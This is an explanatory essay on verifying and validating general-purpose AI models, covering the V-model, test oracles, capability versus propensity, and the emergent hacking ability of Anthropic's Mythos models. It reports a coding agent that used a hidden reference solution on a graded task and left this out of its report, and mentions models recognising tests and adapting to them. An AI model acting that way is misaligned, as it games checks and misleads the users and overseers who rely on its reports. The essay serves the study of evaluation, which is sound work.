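# Verifying general-purpose AI models without a design: testing as a search for capabilities

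## What do verification and validation mean, and what does each need?

Engineers verify and validate a product before people rely on it. Verification checks the product against a written statement of what it must do, and validation checks whether it meets the real needs of its users. Engineers developed both practices for products such as aircraft controls and car electronics, where a team writes requirements, derives a design from them and then builds to that design.

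Developers train general-purpose AI models, the large neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large amounts of data, and no design document lists what the finished model can do. Much of the testing is therefore a search, in which developers and outside evaluators try to find out whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network. People discover some abilities only after release. How much such a search can establish depends on what verification needs, which is easiest to see in conventional engineering.

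### The V-model

The V-model is a V-shaped diagram of a development project that places each design stage opposite a testing stage. Engineers in Germany and the United States developed it independently in the 1980s, and it has since spread to government, defence and commercial projects.

A project starts at the top left of the V, where the team learns what users need through interviews, observation and prototypes. Engineers turn these needs into requirements, which are "shall" statements precise enough to check. Next, the architecture divides the system into components and specifies what passes between them. Detailed design then describes each unit's inputs, logic and error messages, so that a programmer can write the code directly from it. The code is at the bottom of the V.

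The tests on the right side use the same documents in reverse order. Unit tests check one small piece of code by itself against the detailed design. Integration tests join the pieces and check their interaction against the architecture. System tests check the whole product against the requirements, and acceptance tests check it against the original need by having users try it under realistic conditions. Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has the same structure for software. The text published by BSI, the British standards body, runs from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to unit testing, integration testing and, finally, verification of the safety requirements.

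The team writes the test plans on the way down the left side of the V. Whoever drafts a requirement can also draft its system test, long before there is anything to run, so the pass condition does not depend on what the finished product does. Checking can also start before the right side of the V. *System Verification*, by Snoderly and Faisandier, applies the word "verification" to any element of a project, including a document or a single requirement. An engineer who checks the architecture against the requirements for missing components is therefore already doing verification.

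Critics of the V-model, especially advocates of agile development, who build software in short cycles, find it rigid. They also make the fair objection that test scripts written in advance lead testers to look for what they expect to find, which is a more serious problem for trained models than for ordinary software.

### Two questions and several definitions

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known version of the distinction in a 1984 article, where he summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

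NASA's systems engineering handbook links each question to a document. Verification shows that the product meets every "shall" statement in the approved requirements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation checks the product against the concept of operations, a description of how people will use the system, under realistic or simulated conditions with typical users in mind. The two activities can look identical. A team might run a machine through the same manoeuvre twice, once to compare a measurement with a requirement and once to see whether the machine is useful for the mission.

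Other definitions show how much verification depends on earlier documents. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* includes one from the standard IEEE 1012 (SEBoK is the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference work). It defines verification as evaluating whether the products of a development phase "satisfy the conditions imposed at the start of that phase". Without such conditions, the definition cannot be applied.

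Functional safety engineers use the words a little differently. Their general standard for electrical and electronic systems, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines verification in Part 4 as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence that the requirements have been fulfilled" (IEC, 2010). It defines validation in almost the same words, but for "the particular requirements for a specific intended use". A note ties validation to the safety requirements specification, which the system must meet in all respects. So an engineer who follows IEC 61508 validates against a document too, and neither term fully covers Boehm's second question, whether this was the right product to build.

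Ladkin's chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* (2017) critiques these definitions. Ladkin points out that requirements can be wrong because the team never thought of some circumstance, or because specialists in different parts of a system wrote requirements that contradict each other. Suppose the software then meets its specification in full but behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. If "requirements" means the specification, the software has passed. It is also hard to say that validation failed, because a situation nobody foresaw can hardly be called a "specific intended use". Ladkin concludes that the standards have no term for this case.

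Ladkin thinks the definitions fit better when one company sells a box that performs some general task and a second company wants the box for a particular system. The first verifies that the box performs the task, and the second validates that it does so under the conditions of that system. This reading requires the seller to be able to state the general task, which is easy for a box with one function.

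The wider sense of validation, used in NASA's handbook and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, is more useful for AI models because it keeps the real need separate from any written statement of it.

### A worked example: cutting motor torque

A hypothetical electric car shows how the documents and tests connect. The accelerator pedal has a sensor, and a monitoring circuit raises a fault signal when the sensor fails. Drivers need to keep control of the car when this happens. The engineers turn this need into requirement R-7: when the fault signal appears, the drive system shall bring motor torque below 5 newton-metres within 50 milliseconds.

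The architecture divides up the 50 milliseconds. The control software has 15 to detect the fault and issue a zero-torque command, the data link to the power electronics has 5, and the power electronics and motor have 25 for the current to die away. The remaining 5 are held in reserve.

In the detailed design, the software reads the fault signal every 5 milliseconds. A single reading could be electrical noise, so the software acts only after two fault readings in a row. It then sets the torque command to zero and holds it there until the driver restarts the car. In the worst case, the fault appears just after a reading, so the first fault reading comes about 5 milliseconds later and the second about 10 milliseconds later. That leaves about 5 of the allotted 15 milliseconds for computing.

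A programmer writes the function, and a tester feeds it made-up readings. After one fault reading followed by a normal one, the torque command should be unchanged. After two fault readings in a row it should be zero, and it should still be zero when the signal clears. The tester needs no opinion about cars to judge any of this, because each expected value comes from the detailed design. The higher levels work in the same way, and a traceability record ties them together:

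| Written on the way down | Test on the way up | Condition for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need N-1: drivers keep control when the pedal sensor fails | Track trial with ordinary drivers | Drivers stay in lane and stop safely | Failed on a steep hill |
| Requirement R-7: torque below 5 newton-metres within 50 ms | System test on a motor test bench | Measured torque is below the limit in time | Passed, 38 ms |
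| Architecture A-3: 15 ms for software, 5 ms for the link | Integration test with a simulated fault signal | Zero command reaches the power electronics within 20 ms | Passed, 13 ms |
| Detailed design D-12: two fault readings set torque to zero and hold it | Unit test with made-up readings | Command is zero after the second reading and stays there | Passed |

Because the design assigns a share of the time to each part, the engineers can also use a failure to decide where to look first. If the integration test had taken 24 milliseconds but the unit test had passed, they would have checked the data link and the software scheduling before the function itself.

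Engineers read such a record in both directions. They read from requirements to tests to find requirements that nobody has tested, and from code back to requirements to find code that nobody asked for, such as a leftover laboratory routine that lets the motor exceed its rated torque for a few seconds. An unexplained routine counts as a finding even if it has never caused trouble, and the team must remove or justify it. NIST's *Special Publication 500-234* (1996), on software in health care, similarly describes verification and validation as an aid in determining that requirements are implemented correctly and completely and are traceable to system requirements. Conventional engineering deals with unspecified abilities by reading from code back to requirements. This works because people can read the code and the design, neither of which a trained model offers in a usable form.

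Verification could have supplied every row except the top one. The car passed every technical test and still rolled backwards on a hill, because it did exactly what R-7 required. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* explains that a product can pass every formal check and still fail its users if the requirements did not capture what they needed. The remedy is a better requirement, perhaps one that allows reduced torque when a second sensor still works, followed by a new round of tests.

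### Who or what decides that an output is right?

Each condition in the third column of the table serves as a test oracle, a means of deciding whether an observed output is right or wrong. The term goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research that followed and formally defines the idea.

Barr and colleagues define a test as a sequence of stimuli and observed responses. An oracle D is a function that takes such a sequence, a, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. D may be partial, returning no verdict for some sequences. They also define an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so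 that it accepts everything that is correct. In general an oracle cannot be both. On the motor test bench, an oracle that reads the torque only once, at 50 milliseconds, is unsound because it would accept a motor whose torque drops in time but surges again at 60 milliseconds.

Some oracles return a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a plain verdict. This suits cases where checking takes a lot of resources or where some imprecision is tolerable.

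Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle. The largest group, 317, dealt with specified oracles, which testers take from a formal specification. Another 245 dealt with derived oracles, which testers without a usable specification take from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or a relation that must hold between several outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of x can still check that the program returns the same value for 180° − x. Implicit oracles, covered in 76 publications, require no knowledge of the program's purpose, because a crash or a memory leak is nearly always a fault. The remaining 56 dealt with the lack of an automated oracle, which usually means a person has to judge each output.

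The difficulty of finding an oracle is known as the oracle problem, and Elaine Weyuker described a hard case of it in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs. People write some programs to find answers they do not know, so they have nothing to compare the output with. Weyuker and Martin Davis proposed using a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task, perhaps by another team in another language. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistake.

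Ordinary software often lacks a good oracle too. Barr and colleagues report that for many systems, and for most testing in industry, testers have no formal specification and must check behaviour by hand, using informal expectations and knowledge of the field. AI models are sometimes easier to check. If the task is to write a program, the tester can run it, and a proof checker can check even a proof that nobody had found before. But an oracle of this kind only checks the output for one task. It doesn't help testers choose which other tasks to include, which the requirements determined in the torque example. When many different answers would be acceptable, as with advice on a legal dispute, testers rely on human judges or another model, and neither is reliably correct.

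### How a frontier model is made, and what it can do as against what it tends to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It begins as a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are mostly random at first. In pretraining, the developer's computers feed the network an enormous amount of text, often with images and other data. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The network learns grammar, facts, programming and much else this way. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, where training strengthens the patterns that led to successful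 attempts. Finally, developers or customers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. People write the training program, choose the data and set the goals of each stage, but nobody writes the weights, which hold the model's abilities.

Testers of general-purpose AI models distinguish capability from propensity. A capability is something a model can be brought to do under some conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is what the model tends to do in given conditions. A model might refuse every ordinary request to write malicious software, then write it competently once a tester has trained it to stop refusing. That model has the capability but, under ordinary conditions, a low propensity to use it. A model can also have a propensity to attempt something it lacks the capability to do, as when it often tries to fix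 a program it does not understand and fails.

Propensities and capabilities call for different tests. To measure a propensity, testers fix the conditions, run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs, so the result holds for those conditions and perhaps for similar ones. To find a capability, they vary the conditions and look for any that produce it. One clear success shows that the capability exists, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because untried conditions might still produce it. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

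Conventional requirements seldom need this distinction. R-7 specifies what the drive system shall do when a signal arrives, and the same code in the same state does the same thing each time. Engineers worried about what the motor could be made to do can look up its rated torque and read the code that limits it. For a trained model, what it could be made to do is often the most important safety question, and testers have to answer it largely by trying.

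## Why does a trained general-purpose model have no design to check it against?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners, largely because the model was very good at finding flaws in widely used software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic could not look up where this ability came from, the way car engineers can look up an unexplained routine in a traceability record. It learned how strong the ability was by testing the finished model. It did, however, have a lot in writing about how it had made the model.

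### What developers write down

Developers publish a summary of this material in a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It adds that post-training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should act. Internal records go much further, down to each line of training code. Developers can check a lot against them:

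| What developers specify | What they can check against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: layers, sizes, form of input and output | The network has the stated layers and returns output in the stated form | Which skills the weights will hold |
| Training code | The code computes each update correctly and skips no data | What correct code will make of the data |
| Loss function: the score that pretraining reduces | The loss on text kept out of training | Which abilities lie behind the score |
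| Data mix: sources, proportions and filters | The mix matches the plan, and the filters remove what they should | What the network will pick up, including skills that no single document teaches |
| Reward signals in post-training | The grader scores sample answers correctly, and average reward rises | Other ways to earn the reward, and other skills that the same training strengthens |
| Written behaviour documents, such as a constitution | Sampled answers follow the written rules | What the model is able to do, since these documents mostly cover conduct |

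Two models can pass every check in the middle column and still differ widely in ability. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, described the data and post-training in almost the same words as the April card. But the company reported stronger hacking skills than in any model it had released before. Internal records would show differences that the published summaries leave out, but those records also describe what went into the model.

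Of the six items, the data probably has the most influence on what a model can do, and engineers tend to check data less carefully than code even in ordinary software. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote to a software engineering conference, gives the example of a faulty configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, causing outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company had validated its code in February and thought of the update as only data.

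### Why a low loss does not list abilities

The loss function is the most exact of these specifications, because it is a formula. During pretraining, the network reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average penalty over the N tokens of a text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is close to 0 when p is close to 1, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

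Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and that further training raises the network's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The network now usually solves problems it almost always got wrong before. This lowers the average loss by ln(90)/100,000, or about 0.000045, and a slight improvement in predicting commas could easily lower it more. If a developer sees the loss fall from 2.00 to 1.99, that drop is more than 200 times as large, and many different combinations of small improvements could produce it.

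The formula also scores one token at a time, on text that already exists. To break into a browser, a model has to read code, guess where a flaw might be, run the program, and revise the guess, sometimes for hours. A developer can set a target for the loss in advance and verify that the network meets it. This is verification in the full sense, but only of how well the network predicts text.

### A narrow classifier has a rough specification

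Some machine learning models give testers more to check against. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of traffic signs into 40 types. Its developers collect and label 50,000 photographs, and set a target that, on 10,000 further photographs, the classifier may get at most 1% wrong overall and miss at most one stop sign in a thousand. The labels serve as the test oracle, and the target is an acceptance criterion, a condition for passing that the team fixes before testing. The classifier may misread a sign, but it can only return one of the 40 labels, so it cannot have an unexpected capability such as writing malicious software.

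This specification is still rough, because nobody has defined what a stop sign looks like under snow or behind a branch. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that machine learning breaks the V-model for this reason. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Michael Wagner point out that a network's training data takes the place of the requirements. To check whether the data is complete, engineers would need a list of what it ought to contain, and that list would be the missing requirements document. Training also has no real counterpart to the step from detailed design to code, and engineers can't review the weights as they would code, so they may not notice that the network relies on an accidental pattern in the photographs.

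Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, draw a milder conclusion. They find the classical V-model suitable only to a limited extent and propose to repair it by running it in repeated, data-driven cycles. One project they build on breaks a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, into scenarios that engineers can design for and test. They also cite Tesla, which runs new networks silently in customers' cars and has written more than 200 triggers that flag likely mistakes and bring back useful data. This seems a reasonable answer to Koopman for cars, because the task is known to be driving. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable domain to divide up, because customers use the same weights for legal advice, chemistry homework and software,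 and the output can be any text.

Shaw argues that any assurance about the results of both kinds of system can only be probabilistic, because a generative model makes statistical predictions, whereas conventional engineers build confidence through reasoning, domain knowledge and expert judgment. Shaw describes the results with the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct". Engineers have long dealt with randomness in sensors and input data, but Shaw regards the statistical basis of language models as a different kind of uncertainty.

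The keynote's other main theme is tacit context, meaning the expertise, habits and unspoken expectations that determine whether software suits its purpose. People rarely write these down, so they leave only what Shaw calls a "digital shadow" in the records from which models learn. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several teams used AI to infer programs' architecture from their code. They mostly recovered the modules and their connections, but mostly not the abstractions that had led to that structure. A developer who knows exactly which documents were in the training data may therefore still not know how much tacit context a model has learned.

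Shaw is also sceptical about conventional software, so the contrast between designed programs and trained models is not a simple one. Engineers seldom have a complete specification and usually stop when the result is good enough for the job. The reasons behind a design often exist only in the memory of the people who worked on it. But a colleague can still ask those people why they made a choice, which isn't possible for an individual weight in a trained network because nobody chose it.

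### Grown rather than built

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the inner workings of neural networks, likes to say that generative AI systems are grown more than built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats this in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed that feature, whereas a generative model is more like a plant or a bacterial colony. The developers set the conditions for growth, but they can't predict the exact structure that results, and they find it hard to explain. Amodei's remedy is interpretability, research that tries to work out the mechanism by studying the finished network.

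Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They compare the engineers to a biologist who has read out a complete genome and can list every letter, but can't say how the organism will behave. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights well and can print out any weight, but they still can't explain from this why the model gives a particular answer. One can accept this description without accepting the book's forecast, as Amodei's far more hopeful essay shows.

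The metaphor can make developers sound more passive than they are. Much of post-training now consists of tasks that developers picked because they wanted a particular skill, above all coding, and they measure that skill throughout. Sometimes they try to weaken a skill instead. ITPro reported that Anthropic had tried to reduce the hacking performance of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. A developer who trains for coding and gets a model that codes well has, in a loose sense, specified that ability and verified it. The important question for safety is how far such choices also determine the abilities that nobody chose, and Mythos Preview is the best-documented case.

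### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment.

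Anthropic notes in the system card that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes mostly show how reliably the model exploited those two. Across that test and a variant without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. A broader test also found Mythos Preview more capable. Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

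Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this ability. They call it "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws. The cyber chapter of the system card, published the same day, describes the ability at length without stating whether Anthropic trained for it.

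Results from a later model give some support to this account. In the launch post for Claude Opus 5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic writes that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 was still better at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that full exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox flaws rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. On a newer version of the open-source test, the share of targets on which the model achieved at least a memory-safety crash rose from 38.5% to 79.4%.

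The same card contains evidence that general ability is only part of the explanation. Opus 5 roughly matches Claude Mythos 5, a stronger hacking model, on many tests of general capability. It also comes very close on the open-source test, where Mythos 5 scored on 80% of targets. But Mythos 5 took complete control of 13 targets in that test, compared with 4 for Opus 5, and wrote 221 Firefox exploits, compared with 131. If skill at exploitation depended only on general skill, these gaps should be smaller. The choice of training tasks may explain them, or Mythos 5 may be stronger in a way that the general tests miss.

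Training can also strengthen skills that nobody intended to teach. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever completes the task, so if the quickest way to finish a programming exercise is to bypass a file permission, the model gets practice at bypassing file permissions. "Not explicitly trained" therefore describes what Anthropic intended and doesn't identify which training episodes built the ability. Even with all the training records for its later models, Anthropic has to infer where an ability came from. It writes that any cyber skill in Opus 5 "likely" comes from general improvements, and it uses the same word for Claude Sonnet 5.

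Anthropic's account is probably mostly right, but it has an uncomfortable implication. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it noted that if hacking skill is a by-product of broader gains, further increases could follow quickly, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In that case, a developer would have to test for hacking skill even if its training plan left hacking out.

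### Predictable trends and sudden abilities

Even without a design, developers might know what to expect from a model if its abilities grew predictably, as overall performance often does. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also used somewhat larger runs to predict the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems.

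Individual abilities have been harder to forecast. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), using three-digit addition as one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it appears only in larger models, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

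Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a grader accepts a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, passes with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the pass rate rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also made smooth progress in image models look sudden by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

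This correction removed much of the mystery from the early examples. It helps less with safety, where the all-or-nothing outcome often matters most, because an incomplete exploit does not give an attacker control of a machine. ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, records both kinds of score. It awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a full exploit. In Anthropic's runs with a prompt to keep trying, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 flags per attempt and Opus 5 averaged 10.14. Across all runs, the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. A forecaster who had followed the flags would have been less surprised by that rise, but only after someone had thought to build a benchmark for exploits and divide the work into 16 steps.

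The dispute has since become a more practical question of how well anyone can forecast a specific skill. In another paper in 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found part of the reason this remained so difficult. A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how much probability it gives to a few particular wrong answers as well as to the right one, and these probabilities are hard to predict.

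Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on writing exploits, into one index of hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. For finding vulnerabilities, Epoch AI could not separate the effect of better models from that of a surge in spending on the search. AISI, which had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, likewise called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anyone planning by the trend would not have expected this level of ability until about November.

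Anthropic's index of general capability also began rising faster. Its slope up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier slope, depending on where analysts placed the break in the trend. The company attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details confidential. Extrapolating a past trend cannot account for advances that have not yet been made.

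Trends also describe averages over many tasks. AISI bases them on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. It calls such measures "inexact predictors of performance" because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Anthropic could tell from early signs during training that Mythos Preview would probably be very capable in general, and it held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use the model widely. But the company found out that the model could break into every major operating system and web browser by having it try.

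## Does verification turn into validation when the design is missing?

When Anthropic set Mythos Preview to work on browsers and operating systems, it had no requirement to compare the results with. Testing of this kind can seem to be no longer verification at all. The argument for that view has three steps:

1. Verification checks a product against a design that existed before the test.
2. A general-purpose model has no design that covers its capabilities.
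3. So no test of those capabilities is verification. A test can only ask whether the model is acceptable in use, and that is validation.

If this collapse argument is right, a developer who reports having verified a model's capabilities has only judged the model good enough.

### Is the argument sound?

Verification needs requirements, but not a full design. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, uses the definition in the quality standard ISO 9000, under which verification ensures that what a team has produced meets the input requirements. In the torque example, the test bench compared the motor with requirement R-7, so the result would have been the same if the engineers had lost every architecture document. But they would have lost the unit and integration tests, which let them trace a failure to one part. NIST notes that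 methods that divide a system into parts are often hard to apply to AI.

Models lack a design for their capabilities, apart from skills such as coding that developers deliberately train. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, says that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She concludes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that even rigorous development methods can't settle the model's behaviour in advance.

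The argument's last step is wrong, because an evaluation that isn't verification may not be validation either. NIST treats verification and validation as two types of evaluation with particular goals. According to NIST, validation requires the evaluator to know the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will use the system. Nobody had asked Anthropic for a model that breaks into Firefox, so a count of working exploits doesn't show whether the model meets a user's need.

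### Accepting the collapse

Some testers may still prefer to call everything validation. That would at least push them to test under realistic conditions with real users, and it would stop developers from using the word "verification" to make their tests sound like proof.

"Acceptable" then has no fixed meaning, because a developer can decide that the results are acceptable after seeing them. It is also unclear who should decide. An insurance company can validate a chatbot that summarises claims, and the result will stand whether or not the underlying model can write browser exploits. But most of the people those exploits would harm are not the insurer's customers, and their interests don't appear in the insurer's statement of needs.

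### Verifying against a partial specification

Verification is still possible wherever somebody has written down a checkable requirement, even if most of the model's behaviour remains unspecified. For example, the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes the rule that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

To check this rule, testers first have to decide what counts as sincere. A customer who asks because they suspect that "Anna" in a support chat is software wants to know, but a user who has set up a detective story and asks the detective whether he is human is playing a game. Suppose the testers write 20 sincere versions of the question, put each to the model under 10 personas, and run every combination 15 times. A person or a second model then looks for denials in the 3,000 replies.

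One clear denial shows that the model breaks the rule. If the testers find none in 3,000 conversations, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of denials is below about 0.1%, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That bound applies only to conversations like the ones they sampled, and even there it doesn't show that the model never breaks the rule. The test is still verification, because the requirement came first and the result could have contradicted it.

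Security requirements can be easier to check. A company might require that its assistant send no customer records outside the company network. Testers can check this in the network log without interpreting any language, and engineers can enforce it with ordinary software around the model. But testers have to examine the whole system. NIST gives the example of an organisation that defines system security as the security of the model alone, so its findings leave out the infrastructure.

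A capability threshold, a stated level of some dangerous ability that triggers further precautions, is also a partial specification. Testers face the usual difficulty of showing that a model has not crossed it, and a threshold can only be set for an ability that someone has already thought of.

The security firm Trail of Bits, which published Khlaaf's paper, took a similar view in comments to a US government agency. It said that accountability practices can work without legal standards only insofar as they assess claims that developers have already specified. Because developers choose how many such claims to make, they have some control over how much anyone can verify.

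### Specification bugs

Yoav Hollander helped invent the standard method for verifying computer chips. In Foretellix's July 2026 post *When is misalignment just a bug?*, he argues that many cases of misalignment, in which an AI system doesn't do what its owners intend, have the same structure as ordinary engineering faults. Often the system did what people requested, but the request didn't match what they wanted. He calls these specification bugs and gives a real example in which a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had written that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it.

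Hollander's main illustration is an imaginary medical system that works carefully when a doctor is watching and carelessly otherwise. In its training data, doctors were present mostly in severe cases, so the system learned to respond to the doctor's presence instead of the severity. Testers can expose the fault by varying the two conditions separately until they reach a severe case with no doctor. This is a small example of coverage-driven verification, Hollander's own method, in which testers sample systematically from the situations a system might meet and record which ones they have covered.

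Hollander then tentatively compares a list of six such problems with Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The simplest kinds, such as a missing rule or a misleading correlation, do not clearly appear there, perhaps because developers fix them before release. Cases in which the model did something it recognised as undesired are more prominent. One coding agent found a finished reference solution in a project's history, recognised that the task was graded, used the solution, and did not mention this in its report to the user. Another clause about honesty would probably not have helped, because Claude's constitution already requires honesty. The case is therefore a plain failure to meet a written requirement, which is what verification is meant to detect.

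Foretellix's post excludes strategic deception, in which a system recognises tests and adapts its behaviour to them, though Hollander accepts that most of the risk may lie there. The list also doesn't cover abilities beyond those a model needs for its task. Missing a rare disease is a bug in a medical model, but being able to write exploits doesn't violate any requirement unless someone has specified that the model shouldn't be able to.

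Hollander expects the specification of a capable system to start thin and grow, mostly through testing. This gives verification a modest role. Once testers have found an ability in one model, the developer can write a requirement about it for the next, and testers can verify that requirement. They still need a different kind of testing to find new abilities.

### Khlaaf's objection to borrowed terms

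Khlaaf would probably object to treating a better specification as a safety measure. Because a system can meet its specification and still hurt people, safety engineers analyse its hazards separately and derive safety requirements from them. On this view, making a model follow human values is a system requirement like any other. Developers who call that "safety" can skip asking what harm a model might do while working as intended.

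A hazard analysis might have caught the delivery robot's problem by asking what harm a stationary robot could do on a crossing. Hollander, however, thinks no one can list such faults beforehand, even though they are obvious afterwards. Khlaaf's approach seems stronger when the setting is narrow enough for a team to work through, as with a robot on a pavement, than when users can type anything into a model.

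Khlaaf also shows how AI researchers have taken over the names of safety and security techniques without the conditions that make them work:

- In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf suggests that boundary testing, a verification technique for extreme or unusual inputs, would often be the right name.
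- Failure modes and effects analysis, as hardware engineers use it, relies on measured rates of random failure in known parts. Software failures are systematic, and a model has no list of parts with failure rates.
- A safety integrity level sets a target for how rarely a safety function may fail when something calls on it. Software engineers justify such a level with increasingly rigorous methods, including formal verification, many of which do not transfer to machine learning models.

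The warning about red teaming has held up well. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the term for third-party safety and security evaluation in general, which is broader than either meaning Khlaaf distinguishes. NIST acknowledges that some uses of the term conflict with one another and with its use in other fields. A buyer who reads that a model has passed red teaming could easily assume that the testing was more rigorous than it was.

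### Measurement without a verdict

The third answer is that much model testing is empirical characterisation, which is neither verification nor validation. For example, a laboratory testing a new alloy measures its strength at several temperatures, its resistance to corrosion and its behaviour under repeated loads. The laboratory reports the values and test conditions without passing or failing the alloy, and an engineer later decides whether it suits a bridge.

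This describes the Firefox experiments well. A count of exploits, reported with the number of attempts and the tools available, is a measurement. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, similarly told NIST that AI evaluation covers more than what NIST calls testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and also includes exploratory testing and measuring abstract qualities.

Models are harder to characterise than alloys, though. Materials scientists have a fairly settled list of properties to measure, and theory for judging how well a small sample represents a whole beam. Model testers have no complete list of abilities to test for, and a different prompt or more computing power can change the result. A model, unlike an alloy, may also recognise that it is being tested. Even with good measurements, a developer still needs a separate criterion for deciding whether to release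 the model.

The same run can serve as characterisation, verification or part of validation, depending on what the testers wrote down before they began. The 250 attempts on Firefox are characterisation if nobody set a limit beforehand, and verification if the developer had written that the model must produce no working exploit. They could contribute to validation if a browser company wanted to know whether the model would help its own security team.

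### Validation needs an intended use

Even if verification did turn into validation when the design is missing, validation would still need an intended use, which a general-purpose model also lacks. "Answering whatever people ask" is too broad to define a realistic trial with typical users.

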